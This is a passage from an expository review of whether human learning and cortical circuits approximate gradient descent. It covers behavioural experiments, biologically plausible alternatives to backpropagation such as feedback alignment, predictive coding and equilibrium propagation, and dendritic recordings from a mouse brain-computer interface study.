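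Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, controlled those statistics by teaching 49 adults about four imaginary planets. The planets' seven properties formed the same kind of hierarchy as in the example above. On each trial, participants chose three properties for a planet and then saw the right answer. They did best on the broadest property and worst on the narrowest, and their choices were closest to those of networks that started with small weights. The difference between levels in how fast accuracy improved fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). The broadest property also belonged to all four planets, so participants could get it right without looking at the planet.

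Networks begin in much the same way. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn to give the average correct output whatever the input. In the example, a network would give 0.25 for "can fly" to both the oak and the canary. They proved that this happens in deep linear networks with a bias term, an adjustable constant added for every input. They also trained people on a hierarchical task for three days and found the same early reliance on the average. But this is weak evidence that people learn by gradient descent, because relying on the average is a sensible strategy for anyone who can't yet tell the items apart.

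### Several weak cues against one strong cue

Stronger evidence would be a mistake that gradient descent predicts but a sensible learner wouldn't make. Suppose a learner must sort objects into two categories, coded +1 and −1. One cue is always right, and three weaker cues are each right 70% of the time. Starting from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent sets each weight in proportion to that cue's correlation with the category, which is 1 for the strong cue and 0.4 for each weak one. If the strong cue then points one way and all three weak cues point the other, the weak cues together outweigh it by 1.2 to 1, and the learner chooses the wrong category.

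The first step doesn't account for the overlap between the cues, since each weight changes as though the others weren't there. Later steps correct for this because the error shrinks as the strong cue comes to determine the output. The weights end at 1 for the strong cue and 0 for the others, so the network reverses its earlier choice for the same object.

*Human learning follows the dynamics of gradient descent* reports an experiment that tested for this reversal. A simple network and human participants learned comparable categories in which several weak predictors competed with a single strong one. Early on, the network and half of the participants relied on the weak predictors. Later, the network and the participants shifted towards the strong one. Hidden Markov models, which infer a learner's unseen strategy from a series of choices, also showed similar transitions between strategies in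 people and networks.

This is better evidence than a matching average curve, because a learner who simply looked for the most reliable cue would have no reason to go through the early phase. But the title overstates the result, since half of the participants did not show the early pattern, and some of them may have been testing one cue at a time.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on a single feature correctly sorted most of the bees. People and small networks both learned the bees that fitted such a rule before they learned the exceptions. But an older psychological theory predicts the same order without any gradient. It holds that people adopt a simple rule and then memorise the cases that break it.

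### Sudden learning

People and animals can sometimes learn from a single event. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid that food from then on. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can reproduce this if the step size, αβ, is 1, because one step then removes the whole error. But a learner with that step size would always expect whatever happened last time, which works badly when cues are unreliable. One-trial learning is therefore a problem for a theory with one small, fixed step size, though not for every theory in which errors drive learning.

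A network that has learned slowly can also make good use of a single new fact. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (NeurIPS 2020), Cao, Summerfield and Saxe trained a network on a hierarchy of plants and animals, then taught it that an oak had a new property by changing only the connections to a new output unit. The network extended the property to other items according to their place in the hierarchy. However, the experimenters chose which connections could change, and a person learning a new fact has no such help.

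Explicit rules are a more serious problem. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, reanalysed experiments in which people sorted patterns by a rule about one feature, such as the width of some bars. The usual learning curve averages everyone's performance at each stage of the experiment. If people discover the rule suddenly but at different times, this average still rises smoothly. Smith and Ell instead aligned the participants' learning curves at the moment each person began a sustained run of high accuracy.

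In one experiment, participants averaged 56% correct before that moment and 97% after it, and most of the gain came between two successive blocks of six trials. Aligning participants' learning curves at that moment can exaggerate the jump, because the moment is chosen where performance happened to rise. Smith and Ell found with simulated learners that the exaggeration was negligible for jumps as large as these.

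Smith and Ell then tested two established models of category learning. ALCOVE compares each new item with remembered examples and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, while COVIS includes a separate system for learning rules. They tried 8,960 combinations of settings for ALCOVE and 23,040 for the rule system in COVIS. Both models' accuracy appeared to jump, but only because of how the analysis lined up the data. At the settings that best fitted the human data, ALCOVE's true accuracy was already above 90% just before its apparent jump. Smith and Ell concluded that "Humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks".

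Deep linear networks show that small, steady changes to weights can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, so that conclusion goes too far. But there is a limit to how abrupt these changes can be. In the example with the canary and the salmon, the network took about three times as long to half learn the finest distinctions as to go from 10% to 90% learned. Raising that ratio to ten would require a starting strength of about 10⁻¹⁹. Depth alone could plausibly explain a jump that takes six trials after a wait of twenty, but the same jump after two hundred trials would need further explanation.

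In one of Smith and Ell's experiments, people learned the rule easily even when they received only summary feedback at the end of each block. This result seems harder to explain, because Adaline's rule needs an error for each input and so can't use such feedback. Trial-and-error methods can learn from a summary score, but they are slow. A person who has a possible rule in mind can try it for a block and see whether the score improves.

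Sudden insight can happen without a deliberate search. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) showed 99 people clouds of moving coloured dots and asked them to press one of two keys. At first only the direction of motion predicted the correct key. Later, without any announcement, colour began to predict it too. Motion was very hard to see on some trials, so a sudden improvement on those trials suggested that a participant had discovered that colour predicted the answer.

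In a task where colour became useful partway through, 49 participants improved more abruptly than anyone in a control group for whom it never did. Löwe and colleagues trained 99 tiny networks on a version of the same task, and 46 met the equivalent criterion for abruptness. On average, people switched to using colour 130 trials after it became useful, and networks switched after 175.

These networks learned by gradient descent with a few additions. They multiplied each input by a weight and then by a gate, both of which were adjustable. The loss included a penalty proportional to the size of each gate (L1 regularisation), which pushed the gates for useless inputs towards 0. Löwe and colleagues also added random noise to every update. While colour was useless, its gate stayed near 0, so noise could change the colour weight without affecting behaviour.

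Once colour became useful, the gate opened only if the benefit of opening it exceeded the penalty. In their setup this requires, roughly,

error × 0.22 × colour weight > 0.07

When colour became predictive, the average colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others. The gate starts to open when the error exceeds about 0.27 with a weight of 1.2, or about 0.8 with a weight of 0.4. Once it opens, the gate and the weight reinforce each other, as w1 and w2 do, and performance rises quickly. When Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the larger colour weights from the start, the proportion that switched suddenly rose from 46% to 71%.

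A sudden switch in behaviour doesn't imply a special mechanism for insight, because Löwe and colleagues have shown that gradient descent can produce insight-like behaviour under particular conditions. It isn't yet known whether those conditions hold in people. The close match between their 49 people and 46 networks is less impressive than it looks, because the proportion of networks that switched suddenly depended on the noise, rising from none without noise to all with enough of it. The match also depended on the kind of penalty, because networks with a squared penalty, or with none, mostly discovered colour sooner and lacked the human mixture of early switchers, late switchers and people who never switched.

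### How many learning rules fit the same curves?

Cao and colleagues varied the learning rule. Their networks all learned the same hierarchy of eight items and 15 properties, under a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One setting controlled how strongly the output layer fed back to the hidden layer during learning. The other added either Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, or anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens them.

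The rule is gradient descent when both settings are near zero. Positive feedback gives *contrastive Hebbian learning*, which compares the network's activity when it produces its own output with its activity when the experimenter sets the output to the right answer. Negative feedback gives a rule similar to *predictive coding*, in which higher layers cancel the activity they can predict.

| Rule | Final error | Broad-to-narrow stages and illusory correlations |
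|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Zero | Clearly present |
| Contrastive Hebbian learning | Zero | Present |
| Quasi-predictive coding | Zero | Present with moderate feedback, but strong feedback brings most levels together in time |
| Strong Hebbian learning added | Zero, reached quickly | Absent |
| Strong anti-Hebbian learning added | Above zero | Only the broad distinctions appear in the time allowed |

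The developmental patterns rule out some learning rules, since a network can learn the task perfectly without going through anything like a child's stages. But they don't single out gradient descent, because many similar rules produce the same patterns. Even the case against strong Hebbian learning depends on the task. Cao and colleagues deliberately used inputs with no similarities between items, so that any hierarchy had to come from the correct answers. Real birds look alike, and Cao and colleagues accept that Hebbian learning might also produce broad-to-narrow stages if the inputs themselves were hierarchical.

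A learning curve also depends on where the learner starts. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, found that people can learn conflicting associations between images in different contexts, even without an explicit cue to the context. Networks could do this too if their initial weights had the right spread. A comparison with people therefore tests the learning rule and the starting weights together, and when the two don't match, a modeller can often keep the rule and fix the mismatch by changing the starting weights.

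Some gradient-like learning curves may not be directly related to synapses. *Human Strategy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Resembles Policy Gradient Ascent*, by Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, compares how people revise their strategies for learning from rewards with a method that makes small changes to behaviour in the direction that increases reward. Given the acute-angle condition, we would expect this resemblance in anyone who improves a strategy in small steps.

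More behavioural data could narrow the range of candidate learning rules, especially data on odd errors and on how individuals generalise from one new fact. But some rules differ mainly in what happens inside the network. When Cao and colleagues moved the feedback from negative to positive, every network still learned to answer perfectly, so an experimenter who saw only the final answers could not tell them apart. The hidden units, however, went from mainly separating plants from animals to mainly separating close relatives such as oak and pine.

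## Could neurons compute the gradient?

Backpropagation as engineers run it would not work in the cortex. But theorists have designed several circuits that make similar weight changes using signals a neuron could plausibly send, and in simulation the best of them now performs nearly as well as backpropagation on a demanding image task. Most of these designs resolve some of the biological objections but not others.

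### What the objections rest on

In the two-weight network, the rate for w1 was the miss at the output times w2 times x. The input x is available at the first synapse, but the miss has to come back from the output multiplied by w2, the strength of a different synapse. Axons carry fast signals in only one direction, so a separate fibre would have to bring the miss back. The strength of that fibre's synapse would have to stay equal to w2, even as w2 changed.

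This is the *weight transport problem*. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that information can travel backwards along an axon, but orders of magnitude too slowly to help. Cortical areas commonly connect in both directions, but few neuroscientists think the two sets of connections match as precisely as backpropagation requires.

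Neurons would also need to signal whether an error is positive or negative. In the example, the miss was −0.6 at the start and about +2.3 after the oversized step. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, but it could signal a negative error by firing below its resting rate. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) explain in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* why this would work badly. As learning succeeds, errors shrink towards zero, and random variation in firing then flips the sign of the signal, so synapses weaken when they should strengthen. Averaging over many error neurons would help, but each ordinary neuron would need its own group of them.

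Another objection is that computing the gradient requires keeping activity and error separate. A computer can store them as two numbers, but a neuron has only one output. If the hidden unit in the example fires at 0.5 and a correction of 0.48 arrives as extra input, the unit fires at 0.98, and that output doesn't show how much came from the stimulus and how much from the correction.

Finally, backpropagation runs in phases. The network computes its output and stores every activity, then stops processing input while the errors travel back. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) object that real neurons send and receive signals in both directions all the time.

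Weight transport has attracted the most attention and may be the easiest objection to weaken. The objection assumes that learning requires the exact gradient, but the acute-angle condition requires much less.

### Random feedback

Lillicrap and his co-authors replaced the copied weights with random numbers that never change. Let x be the list of inputs, h the activity of the hidden units and e the list of errors at the output, here the target minus the output. W0 holds the weights from input to hidden units, and W holds those from hidden units to output. For a network that only multiplies and adds, backpropagation makes these changes:

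change in W = η · e · hᵀ

change in W0 = η · (Wᵀe) · xᵀ

*Feedback alignment* keeps the rule for W and changes the rule for W0 to

change in W0 = η · (Be) · xᵀ

where B is the fixed random matrix and η is the step size. For the single synapse from input i to hidden neuron j, this means adding up all the output errors, each multiplied by its own random number for neuron j, and then multiplying the total by the input xᵢ and by η. No forward weight appears anywhere in the rule.

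The two-weight network shows how this can work even when the random feedback weight has the wrong sign. Suppose it is fixed at −0.5, although w2 is 0.8. At first w1 falls when it should rise, and the loss climbs from 0.18 to about 1. But w1 soon becomes negative, and the ordinary rule for w2 then pushes w2 down too. Once w2 is also negative, it has the same sign as the feedback weight, so w1 moves in the right direction and the loss falls. If the steps are small, the weights settle at about −1.34 and −0.75, whose product is the target, 1.

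In a large network, random feedback starts at roughly 90 degrees to the signal that backpropagation would send, so it does little harm at first. Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle then shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 2.1% of the test images, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When they randomly removed half of the forward connections and half of the feedback connections, the error was still only 2.4%.

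However, feedback alignment doesn't follow the gradient from moment to moment. If the sign of w2 suddenly flips while the miss stays the same, the gradient for w1 reverses, but feedback alignment keeps changing w1 in the old direction. The rule works because the forward and feedback weights have had time to align.

It also requires separate axons to deliver an individual error signal to each hidden neuron, and that signal must alter the neuron's plasticity without altering its firing. Guerguiev and colleagues point out that every hidden neuron would have to be paired with a feedback neuron or circuit, and they knew of no evidence for this arrangement in the neocortex. The problem of signed errors also remains.

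### Letting changes in activity carry the error

In 2020, Lillicrap and different co-authors proposed that feedback changes a neuron's activity and that this change is the error signal. They called learning rules based on this idea "neural gradient representation by activity differences", or NGRAD.

Suppose the hidden unit is firing at 0.5 and the output at 0.4 when the right answer arrives and drives the output up to 1. If the feedback connection is as strong as w2, the rise of 0.6 at the output raises the hidden unit by 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Multiplying this change by the input gives the same update to w1 as backpropagation. The firing rates stay positive throughout, and the direction of the change gives the sign of the error. The unit doesn't need a second output line because the firing rate on one line carries its activity, and the change in that rate carries the error.

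The calculation requires the feedback to be as strong as w2, so differences in activity solve the problem of signs but not weight transport. Theorists can combine these differences with random or learned feedback, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

O'Reilly's temporal derivative model is the most detailed anatomical proposal of this kind. In this model, the cortex predicts what will happen next and then receives the outcome, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds. The comparison between the two involves the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex). Many fairly weak connections from layer 6 of the cortex produce the prediction in the pulvinar. A few very strong connections from layer 5 of lower areas then impose the outcome there, but only briefly, because the layer 5 cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar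 sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex, and connections between cortical areas spread the difference further.

Each synapse must then detect whether activity rose or fell between prediction and outcome. O'Reilly suggests that it does this through two competing enzymes driven by the same calcium signal. CaMKII strengthens the synapse and tracks recent activity, while DAPK1 weakens it and responds more slowly. When activity rises, CaMKII has the stronger effect and the synapse strengthens. When activity is steady, however high, the two effects cancel. A simple Hebbian rule would predict strengthening when activity is steady and high, but O'Reilly cites an experiment on pairs of neurons that supports his prediction instead.

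He says the resulting signal closely approximates the backpropagated gradient. The model still has phases, but the bursting cells would produce them without interrupting perception. The model's main weakness is timing, because prediction and outcome have to arrive in the right order throughout the cortex, and each synapse has to compare them over the right tenth of a second.

### Neurons that carry errors

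In *predictive coding*, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons signal the mismatch. During learning, the input and the correct output stay fixed while the activity in between settles at the values that minimize the total squared mismatch. The weights change only after the activity has settled.

In the two-weight network, the settling hidden activity h minimises

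½(h − w1 · x)² + ½(target − w2 · h)²

With w1 at 0.5, w2 at 0.8, and both x and the target at 1, h rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. This leaves an error of 0.29 at the hidden unit and 0.37 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. That gives 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 for w1 and 0.37 × 0.79 = 0.29 for w2. Backpropagation gives 0.48 for w1 and 0.30 for w2, so the two updates are about 13 degrees apart in direction.

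Both quantities in the rule are available at the synapse. But the hidden unit settled at 0.79 only because the output error reached it through a connection of strength w2, so standard predictive coding still needs matched weights.

O'Reilly thinks the anatomy is wrong as well. Predictions, outcomes and errors would each need segregated pathways, and he finds no significant evidence of that segregation in a cortex where everything is so densely interconnected. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, interpret the evidence differently. They cite responses to unexpected events across many cortical areas and species, and conclude that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex work as error neurons. (Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex.)

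Their circuit puts these error neurons alongside pyramidal cells in layer 5 that represent the stimulus or the prediction. Classical predictive coding recomputes a mismatch in every area. In this circuit the error neurons pass errors directly from area to area along their own pathway, and also deliver them to nearby representation neurons. The weights carrying representations then follow

rate of change of W = (voltage of the cell body − the part predicted by its inputs) × activity of the sending neuron

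Whatever the inputs fail to predict must come from the error neurons, so the bracket contains the teaching signal. All signals flow continuously, and learning never stops.

The rule becomes exact backpropagation if the errors influence the representation neurons only very weakly, the areas form a strict hierarchy, and each error neuron pairs perfectly with one representation neuron. Max and colleagues relaxed these conditions, for instance by allowing loose pairing and basing the connections between areas on measurements from the monkey visual cortex. Their networks learned as well as equivalent ones trained by backpropagation, sometimes even with weight changes up to 90 degrees away from those of backpropagation. This needn't violate the acute-angle condition, because the comparison appears to be with a separate network, and two networks whose weights have diverged can have different downhill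 directions.

Some of the original objections still apply to the model. Its error neurons can produce negative outputs, which no real neuron can, and the authors leave this for later work. They also set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights instead of using a separate rule that could learn them. Learning still worked with large variations among the representation neurons but failed with small variations among the error neurons, mainly because shifting an error neuron's baseline can reverse the sign of its signal. This is close to the difficulty that Guerguiev and his co-authors had predicted. Experimenters could test the model by injecting the same noise into both kinds of cell, which should have very different effects.

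### Errors in the far branches of a neuron

Different parts of a neuron can have different voltages. A pyramidal cell receives its inputs through two groups of branches, called basal and apical dendrites. Basal dendrites lie near the cell body and mostly receive signals from the senses or lower areas. Apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the cortex and mostly receive feedback from higher areas. Because the apical dendrites are electrically distant from the cell body, they could in principle hold the cell's error separately from its activity in the cell body.

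Guerguiev and his co-authors built this into a simulated network with 500 hidden neurons and random feedback weights. The network first processed an image without a teaching current, then with one that pushed the output towards the right answer. Each hidden neuron compared the voltage in its apical dendrites between these two periods, so the network still needed distinct phases. It classified handwritten digits better than a network without a hidden layer, so useful error information was reaching the hidden neurons.

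Galloni and his co-authors proposed a rule, *dendritic target propagation*, that uses inhibition to produce the error. Higher layers excite the apical dendrites, and local inhibitory neurons learn to fully cancel that excitation when no teaching signal is present. A teaching signal changes the activity of the output neurons and therefore the excitation they send down. The inhibition no longer matches the excitation, and the difference, which can be positive or negative, is the error. The dendrite's voltage determines how the synapses change. It also shifts the neuron's firing, which passes the correction to the layer below.

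This model respects some constraints that most others ignore. Each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory and can't switch, and the rule still works when the network learns its upward and downward weights separately. How closely the updates follow the gradient depends on the inhibitory cells. When Galloni and colleagues froze the connections onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory neurons at random values, cancellation failed, the updates were poorly aligned with the gradient, and the network classified digits badly. The teaching signal arrives only after the response to the image has settled, so the order of events still matters even though the neurons never stop signalling.

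It is less certain whether errors computed in dendrites can travel far. Max and his co-authors tested two other dendritic models, one by Sacramento and colleagues and one by Mikulasch and colleagues, in which local inhibition also has to cancel feedback. Each network had to imitate a randomly wired "teacher" network with the same number of areas. The dendritic models fell behind once errors had to cross more than two areas. In at least one of them, the cause was imperfect cancellation, because any leftover excitation acts as an error signal and travels to the next area. The comparison didn't include dendritic target propagation, which may have the same weakness. It is also weak evidence about very deep networks, because even the network trained by backpropagation could not fully solve the task with five areas.

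### How hard should the right answer pull?

In the predictive coding example, the output was forced all the way to the target. A gentler pull gives a better estimate of the gradient. This is the main idea of *equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017 for systems that settle into a state of minimum energy, as a stretched spring does. Let E be the energy and let β be a small number that sets the strength of the pull. The system settles once under E alone and once under F = E + β × loss. For each weight,

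gradient ≈ (1/β) × (slope of F in the nudged state − slope of F in the free state)

where each slope is the rate at which F changes with that weight while the activity stays fixed. The physics of settling does the work of the backward pass.

We can apply this to the same two-weight predictive coding network, where the energy is the total squared mismatch. The updates are 0.41 and 0.28 with β at 0.1, and 0.472 and 0.298 with β at 0.01, which is close to the backpropagation values of 0.48 and 0.30. We can cancel much of the remaining error by pulling the output once towards the target and once away from it, then taking half the difference. With β at 0.1, this centred method gives 0.49 for w1, compared with 0.41 from a single pull.

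Equilibrium propagation generally needs two settled states, so a brain would have to remember one while it reached the other. A predictive coding network needs only the nudged state, because all its mismatches are zero in the free state. The usual versions of both also rely on connections that are equally strong in both directions, which brings back the problem of weight transport.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that a tiny pull is an unnatural restriction that theorists have imposed only to imitate backpropagation. Under a strong pull, activity changes a good deal before any weight does. They call this *prospective configuration* because the neurons first settle into the pattern they should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

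Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects both to hear water and to smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose one weight connects the sight of the river to a hidden unit, two more connect that unit to the two expectations, and all three weights equal 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound, but also the shared first weight, which reduces the expected smell. After a small step, the expected smell has fallen half as much as the expected sound.

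Under predictive coding with both outputs fixed at what the bear experienced, the hidden unit first settles from 1 to 2/3. This creates a new error at the smell output, where the prediction is now too low, so the weight to the smell rises and offsets most of the damage. The expected smell falls by only one seventh as much as the expected sound. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding (2026)* analyses this reduction in interference mathematically for deep linear networks and extends the result to networks whose connections skip layers.

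Song and colleagues report that prospective configuration also learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer image classifier, and that its advantage grew with depth. It also did better when the weights had to change after every example, as an animal's presumably must. They tuned the step size separately for each rule, which makes the comparison fairer. But comparing the rules by number of examples leaves out the time the network needs to settle before each change. These advantages also don't show that gradients are irrelevant, because a rule that departs from the ordinary gradient can still be steepest descent by another measure of distance.

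### How the rules do on hard tasks

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested versions of feedback alignment and of target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. Many did well on the handwritten digits of MNIST, as many learning rules do. They did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 categories. The gap was especially large in networks with local connections, where each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do. For several years, these results were a good reason to doubt the whole research programme.

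Predictive coding had trouble training deep networks. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, explain that its learning signal fades quickly with distance from the fixed input and output, so the middle layers hardly change. They trained networks of up to 128 layers by adding feedback connections that run directly from the output error to selected hidden layers. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, had reached the same depth by rescaling the network. Both papers used simple classification tasks (MNIST and a similar set of clothing images in *Error Highways*), so their results show that signals can cross many layers, but not that the layers are doing anything difficult.

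Later studies used harder images. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 15 hidden layers that performed nearly as well as one trained by backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images in 200 categories. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier then used the full set of 1.28 million images in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026). To their knowledge, nobody had previously trained a predictive coding network at that scale, or used equilibrium propagation to train any network at that scale.

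Their results can be compared directly because the networks behave identically at test time and differ only in how they were trained. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified, with whichever of two losses worked better on each set. The first four rows are for a five-layer network and the last for a ten-layer one.

| Images | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
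| MNIST | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, full size | 33.81% | 32.35% |

The full-size errors are 13.23% and 12.20% if an answer counts as right whenever the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. The first figure is also lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. This is a real advance on where things stood in 2018, but engineers passed this standard long ago, and a ten-layer image classifier is small compared with a language model.

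It also succeeds more as mathematics than as biology. As the network settles, each layer receives the errors of the layer above through the same weights that carry activity forward, so the simulation assumes that weight transport is possible. It also assumes signed errors. Kerjan and colleagues were mainly interested in training physical devices, and they say they did not consider whether hardware could perform the settling efficiently.

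The result also doesn't support prospective configuration. In tests on CIFAR-100, learning worked with β as low as 0.0002, a pull so weak that the updates are almost the same as backpropagation's. The largest network trained by one of these rules therefore succeeded under the conditions that Song and his co-authors consider unnatural. Nobody has yet shown that the advantages they found under a strong pull hold in a network this large.

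### Can Hebbian learning do without an error?

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the rule Donald Hebb introduced in 1949 was the main guide to neuroscientists' theories of learning for decades. It requires no teacher, feedback pathway or signed error. It also has the best physiological support. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* notes that Hebbian plasticity is known to occur in the brain, but that whether and how gradient learning occurs there is an open question.

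O'Reilly nevertheless calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter at the computational level". He argues that it picks up which inputs tend to occur together, but nothing directs that knowledge towards a goal, so there is no reason to expect it to train a network with many layers. He therefore concludes that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, which he considers the only mechanism that has scaled.

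Galloni and his co-authors have evidence for the negative half of this argument. They trained a multilayer network with a Hebbian rule that kept each neuron's total synaptic strength constant, so its synapses had to compete. The hidden neurons became highly selective, but many came to resemble the average image of a digit, and some responded to more than one digit. The layers had organised themselves sensibly but not in a way that suited the task, and the network classified poorly.

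The positive half is more open to dispute. Song and his co-authors, writing before O'Reilly, questioned whether backpropagation should be the standard. It needs many more exposures than a brain does and tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, so a theory that approximates it perfectly might share its faults. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, add that how well a learning method scales depends partly on the machine running it. Backpropagation works very well on digital computers with plenty of shared memory and fast communication. But it has to store activities for the backward pass and keep the layers in step, which is inefficient when memory and processing are spread out, as they are in a brain. Hu, Glatz and Palmer favour errors that each neuron computes in its own dendrites.

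The rules these critics prefer all use a target or a mismatch of some kind, so their objections don't support learning without error signals. They do weaken the inference from "backpropagation scales" to "the cortex approximates backpropagation". Language models give only limited support to O'Reilly's own model, because engineers train them with exact backpropagation rather than an approximation. The closest thing to a large-scale test of an approximation is the ImageNet result, which came from a predictive coding network with explicit errors, a design O'Reilly rejects on anatomical grounds.

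The disagreement is also partly about the word "Hebbian". In predictive coding, a weight changes by the product of the activities on its two sides. This is Hebbian in form, except that one of those activities signals an error. The important difference between such rules is whether information from further along the network has reached the synapse. A plain Hebbian rule fails the test of flipping w2 because no such information arrives. If feedback through w2 shifts the hidden unit's activity before the weight changes, the same product of activities can have the right sign.

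## What have recordings from brains and synapses shown?

When mice learn to control a screen with the activity of a few neurons, the dendrites of those neurons carry different signals depending on how each neuron affects the task. This is probably the most direct observation of credit assignment in a living brain so far. Other recordings show how synapses might respond to such signals, and some show forms of plasticity that don't resemble the small steps of gradient descent.

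### Giving neurons a known effect

In the two-weight network, flipping the sign of w2 reverses the right change to w1, so flipping it is a clean test of gradient estimation. Experimenters normally can't run this test in a brain because they don't know what w2 is. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano. Recording the learner's brain would show changes that accompany learning, but not which neurons should become more active for the learner to play better.

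Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by deciding for themselves what effect each neuron would have. (*Nature* has since published a version of the study.) They used a brain-computer interface, which uses recorded brain activity to control something outside the body. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten pyramidal cells in layer 5 of one cortical area and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The average activity of the P+ cells minus that of the P− cells set the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. A mouse earned sugar water if it brought the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds.

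This arrangement sets each cell's contribution exactly. With four cells in each group, one extra unit of activity raises the difference by 1/4 if it comes from a P+ cell and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes from a P− cell. These numbers correspond to w2. Their signs were chosen at random, so a cell's normal function can't explain which group it was in.

The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed on about half the trials. The mice averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six, mainly by quieting the P− cells while the P+ cells stayed about as active. This improvement is weak evidence of gradient estimation, because trial and error with a single broadcast reward could eventually have separated the two groups too.

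Recordings from dendrites provide better evidence. Francioni and colleagues recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron is active, at two points on each cell's main apical dendrite, one near the cell body and one further out. They worked out how strong the outer signal usually was for a given inner signal, then measured how far each event departed from that. An unusually strong outer signal suggests extra input to the far branches, where feedback arrives according to many theories.

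They compared two-second periods in which the pattern was turning towards the target, so the error was falling, with periods in which the error was rising. The dendrites in the two groups shifted in opposite directions, whereas they should have shifted in the same direction if all the cells received the same broadcast signal. The table gives the average departure from the usual relationship, in standard deviations.

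| Cells | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| P+, far dendrites inhibited | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| P−, far dendrites inhibited | 0.02 | 0.00 |

These differences are small. The reported p-values for the first two rows are below one in a million, but they overstate the certainty. The six mice had at most 30 P+ cells between them, but the analysis includes up to 292, so it must count the same cell on different days as separate cells. The pattern appeared in all six mice, which is more persuasive than the p-values.

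The last two rows come from other mice, in which light switched on a class of inhibitory cells that suppress the far dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared and the mice didn't learn. From day 9 on, they succeeded on 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance. This suggests that learning needs the dendritic signals, but the light also cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by almost 80%. Francioni and colleagues recalibrated the task with the light on, so the mice could still earn rewards. But recalibration can't restore plasticity, and a nearly silent neuron may fail to learn for reasons unrelated to teaching signals.

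The direction of the signals is also hard to explain if they are gradients. Backpropagation would push the P+ cells up and the P− cells down whenever the pattern was short of the target, whichever way it was turning. The dendritic signals instead reversed when the pattern began to turn the wrong way, so they followed the change in the error rather than the error itself. The same reversal would appear if input to the far dendrites simply helped to drive the cells, because extra drive to P+ cells reduces the error and extra drive to P− cells increases it. Francioni and colleagues found that the reversal remained in cells whose activity near the cell body was the same in both kinds of period, which makes this explanation less likely. They accept, though, that the signals might serve moment-to-moment control rather than learning.

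The experiment counts against theories in which the cortex learns only from one broadcast signal, such as a burst of dopamine. But it doesn't single out backpropagation, because Francioni and colleagues note that the results also fit a form of target propagation, which sends targets instead of errors. And because the chosen cells acted directly on the screen, the experiment couldn't show whether errors travel from one cortical area to the next, which is the hard part of credit assignment in a deep network.

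### Can a synapse detect a rise in activity?

O'Reilly's temporal derivative model uses the change in activity between prediction and outcome as a teaching signal. This works only if synapses strengthen when activity rises, weaken when it falls, and stay the same when it is steady.

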